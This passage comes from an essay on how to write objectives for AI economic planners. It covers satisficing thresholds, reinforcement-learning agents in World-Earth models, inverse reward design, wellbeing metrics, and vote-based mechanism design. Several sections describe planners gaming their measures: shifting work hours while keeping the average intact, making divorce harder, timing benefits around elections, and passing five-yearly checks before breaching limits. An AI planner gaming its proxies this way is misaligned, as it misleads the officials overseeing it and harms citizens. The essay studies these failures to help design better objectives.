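where S is the level the system treats as satisfactory. If an action beats S, its value rises the more often the system has tried it, so the system sticks with it. If every action falls short, the values are all negative and frequent use makes an action look worse. Suppose S is 6 percent growth, and the planner has chosen A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Their values are −1.2, −1.2 and −0.55, so the planner switches to C, which has the lowest growth of the three. The paper shows that exploration doesn't settle when S is too high. A real economy under such a planner could get a new tax system every year.

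When no option meets a threshold, an obvious response is to lower it, as people often do. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus, who examined 98 programs that computer science students had written for two optimisation problems. None of the programs calculated the exact optimum. About three quarters followed a pattern described by the economist Reinhard Selten: they dealt with the most urgent goals first, stopped when a result was good enough, and lowered the threshold when they couldn't find one.

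That works well for shopping, but in a planner, deciding which standard to lower is a political choice. Suppose the thresholds are 1 percent growth, no loss of leisure and a 3 percent cut in emissions. B misses the emissions target by two points and C misses the growth target by half a point. The planner gets B if it relaxes the emissions target and C if it relaxes the growth target. It could choose the option with the smallest total shortfall, which is C unless the ministry counts a missing point of growth more than four times as heavily as a missing point of emissions cuts. But that requires the weights that satisficing was supposed to avoid. A ministry that wants to keep control should have the planner report that no option passes and leave any change in the thresholds to ministers.

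Setting the thresholds also requires value judgments. Scientists can estimate how the risk of climate damage rises with emissions, but they can't say how much risk is acceptable. O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide what is "enough" through citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation. The result might disappoint them, since France's climate convention voted against a shorter working week.

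A planner can game thresholds too. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week, and the ministry forbids any fall in average leisure. A planner could have five of them work 52 hours and the other five 28 without changing the average. A threshold for each group of workers would prevent this, but the ministry would need better data and more rules.

Thresholds do have one advantage over maximisation. Once an honest policy meets the threshold, the planner gains nothing from a trick that would improve the figures further. But the incentive to use such a trick is as strong as ever just below the threshold, as the large number of Chinese cities that narrowly met their growth targets suggests. It is probably strongest when no honest policy can meet the threshold, as with Vaid's faulty test.

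### Agents that learned to stay within the boundaries

*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which small neural networks learned to manage very simplified models of the world. The agent's only goal was to stay within limits. In one model, which tracked only carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy, it had to keep carbon below a ceiling and output above a floor of 40 trillion dollars a year. It could promote clean energy through taxes and subsidies, slow economic growth, do both, or do neither.

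Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. The "survival" reward gave the agent one point for every step it spent within the boundaries and nothing otherwise. The other reward rose with the agent's distance from the boundaries.

With enough training, agents with the distance reward always reached an economy that ran on renewable energy and could keep growing. Some agents with the survival reward did the same. Others settled into a fossil-fuelled economy just above the floor on output, where they had to intervene forever and could no longer reach the renewable economy. Both outcomes earned one point per step under the survival reward, so those agents had no incentive to prefer the renewable economy.

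A planner that only has to meet thresholds can satisfy every one of them and still leave a country one bad year away from disaster, with no way out. A ministry could add a safety margin to each threshold, or require that the country would stay within the limits even if the planner stopped intervening. In the model, the renewable economy met this last requirement and the fossil-fuelled one didn't.

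The results don't clearly favour either side of the debate over growth. To stay within the boundaries permanently, the agent had to both slow growth and promote clean energy at first, then rely mainly on clean energy. After that, output could rise without limit, but this was because the model assumed growth and set no limit on materials.

In a more complicated model with seven quantities, a carbon tax at the start pushed consumption below its floor, so the agent learned to introduce the tax later and remove it once renewable energy had matured. Partway through training, agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60. The economy stayed within its limits for decades, then broke the carbon ceiling after year 100, so a government checking such a planner every five years would have found no violations for most of a century.

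Random errors in the agent's observations sharply reduced its success in the more complex model. Economic data contain many errors, so even a planner with well-chosen limits may misjudge how close it is to them.

### An objective that the planner doubts

A planner could also assume that the people who wrote its objective left something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written objective as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that a designer chooses an objective because it works well in the situations the designer has in mind. It may not be a useful guide in other situations.

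Suppose a ministry develops a planner by having it choose between roads. None of the roads affects working hours, and the objective "maximise growth" leads to good choices. The ministry then asks the planner about pensions. An ordinary planner would still maximise growth. A planner that used inverse reward design would take into account that the ministry could have written the same objective whether or not it cared about leisure, because the choice of roads didn't affect leisure.

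In mathematical terms, the planner considers many possible sets of true weights w on growth, leisure and other outcomes. It estimates the probability of each one as

P(w | stated objective) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is how likely those weights seemed beforehand. φ lists the average outcomes that the stated objective produced in the cases the designer had in mind, so w·φ is how good those outcomes would be if w were right. A higher β means the planner trusts the designer's skill more. Z(w) corrects for weights under which almost any written objective would have looked good. In the road example, the change in leisure was always zero, so the weight on leisure has no effect on w·φ, and the planner stays as unsure about that weight as before.

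The planner then has to act despite its uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several cautious methods, including choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose the planner thinks people are equally likely to want growth alone or the weighted sum with weights of 0.5.

| Policy | Score if people want growth alone | Score if the weights are 0.5 | Worst case | Average |
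|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

A planner that compares worst cases chooses B, and one that compares averages chooses C. Neither chooses A, although A ranks highest under the ministry's written objective. The planner could also ask the ministry which objective it meant, and that seems best in this case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world they call Lavaland. The designer wrote an objective for a robot that would cross grass and dirt, but the robot then came across lava. A robot that followed the objective literally drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed about where the target was began to disagree at some locations. The literal robot relied on the sensor in its objective, while the robot that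 used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

In 2015, Ireland's GDP stopped moving in line with household consumption and employment. A cautious planner might have looked for policies that raised all three.

In economic planning, inverse reward design can protect leisure only if the planner considers leisure a possible goal, or at least has data in which a policy that destroys leisure looks unusual. Its caution can also do harm. If changing nothing scores zero and every reform has some chance of being harmful, a planner that judges each policy by its worst case will keep the current one, even in a country where children are dying of preventable diseases.

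The method also assumes that the designers wrote a reasonably good objective for the cases they had in mind. That assumption seems to fail for EconGym's pension authority, whose growth formula was probably reused for convenience. A planner that treated the formula as a careful choice might infer that the designers wanted people to retire later to raise GDP.

### Flourishing metrics and the Human Utility Factor

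Two proposals from 2026 would replace growth or profit with broader measures of human wellbeing. In both, changing the measure does not by itself remove the proxy problem.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, add these up with weights to get a total F, and suggest that an AI could maximise

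R = α·Π + β·F

where Π is a conventional goal such as profit or output. This is another weighted sum, so the choice between A and C would depend on α and β. Ruan and colleagues haven't yet estimated any weights from data.

The indicators are proxies as well. Surveys of wellbeing are slow and expensive, so Ruan and colleagues want to supplement them with records that institutions already collect. The divorce rate is one possible indicator of relational wellbeing, but a planner could lower it by making divorce harder. Ruan and colleagues warn that some indicators are ambiguous. More sick leave, for example, could mean that workers' health is getting worse or that taking time off has become easier.

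They also propose a "return on flourishing", the gain in F divided by its cost. A planner that maximised this ratio could favour small projects. For example, a leaflet campaign that cost 1 million dollars and raised F by 2 units would return 2 units per million dollars, while a hospital that cost 100 million dollars and raised F by 150 units would return 1.5.

Ruan and colleagues don't recommend maximising the ratio, and their rules for approving a project are much better than their formulas. The return must be positive, no kind of wellbeing may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold up under different weights, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their example, a company's AI system raises output by 15 percent but leaves workers with less autonomy, security and meaning in their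 jobs, so the company has to redesign the project. The thresholds block trade-offs that the weighted sum would allow. The framework is untested, and Ruan and colleagues say it isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward function.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, tries to prevent such trades by multiplying:

Human Utility Factor = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

Agency depends on having a job, a living wage and meaningful use of the hours that automation saves. Wellbeing depends on time for family and rest. Economic stability rises with output and employment and falls with inequality. If any part is zero, the whole score is zero, so an AI can't completely ignore any of them.

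As long as no part of the score is zero, the planner can still trade one part for another. Doubling wellbeing exactly makes up for halving agency. The logarithm of the score is the sum of the logarithms of its three parts, so the formula is equivalent to a weighted sum of them.

In Kandasamy's simulation of an economy modelled on the United States, learning agents rewarded only with this score automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Wellbeing rose to between 2.0 and 2.4 because people had so much free time, while agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The combined score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, higher than at the balanced solution Kandasamy calculated, but wages fell below the living wage. With Kandasamy's standard settings, automating 30 hours cuts the wage to about 58 percent of its starting level, below the floor of 85 percent.

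This gives people leisure they can't afford to enjoy, whereas a GDP maximiser gives them income but no time to spend it. Kandasamy concludes that regulators must enforce a separate minimum for redistribution. In the model, redistribution means the share of freed hours that people can use for family, rest or similar purposes. A minimum wage would protect more directly against what went wrong in the simulation.

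### Voting on what a planner designs

Researchers can have an AI design a policy that people will vote for, so that they don't have to choose weights or thresholds themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a game about sharing money.

Four players each received coins in every round. One player always got 10, and the other three got between 2 and 10, depending on the version of the game. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a set of rules determined how to divide it among the players.

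Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Equal division gives everyone 4.4. Paying people in proportion to what they put in gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Paying them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in gives the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. The last method rewards the poor players' sacrifice, but the rich player loses half of what she contributed and may stop contributing.

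Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then had an AI learn rules that won as many votes as possible from these virtual players. New groups played ten rounds under the AI's rules and ten under a rival set, then voted for the set they wanted to use again for real money.

| Rival to the AI's rules | Votes for the AI's rules |
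|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Rules an AI designed for purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rules paid people mainly according to the fraction they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. They did worst in the most unequal games, where they got 47.4 percent against a rule that paid only by fraction, a result too close to show which was better.

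In unequal games, the AI designed for self-interested players paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, which looks like a good way to win three votes out of four. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. A planner that relied on a wrong model of its voters could make the same error with a real tax system.

These voters had better information than most electorates because they had lived under both sets of rules before choosing. Real voters might have to judge a policy before they feel its main drawback, as in the tax simulation by Mi and colleagues. Votes are also an imperfect proxy, since a planner that maximises them could learn to schedule benefits before elections and drawbacks after them.

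Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majorities can mistreat minorities. Suppose a policy gives 60 voters 500 dollars each and costs the other 40 voters 2,000 dollars each. It wins by 60 votes to 40, although the losses add up to 80,000 dollars and the gains to 30,000. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's objective, much as countries write it into law. They also reject "AI government" and see their method as a way to develop proposals that elected officials could adopt.

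*LLM Economist* describes a simulation in which workers voted each tax year on which of them should set taxes, after each candidate had published a platform and a tax schedule. In a society of three, a majority of two kept putting each other in charge, and the third worker's utility stayed about 25 percent below theirs.

With a hundred workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good planner took over and drifted under a poor one. The paper says elections stabilise results in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with these swings. But it also suggests that trying many planners can sometimes beat a fixed tax schedule. All the voters were copies of one small language model with different life stories, so the simulation is better evidence of how a voting rule can fail than of what people would choose.

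Neither experiment included future generations. In Koster and colleagues' game, nothing the players did could harm anyone after the last round. Policy A's extra emissions would harm future generations, who have no vote on it. A vote-maximising planner would consider them only as far as today's voters do. A government could cap emissions before the planner starts maximising votes, much as many constitutions protect some rights from an ordinary majority. But living people would still have to set that cap, and a later majority could raise it.
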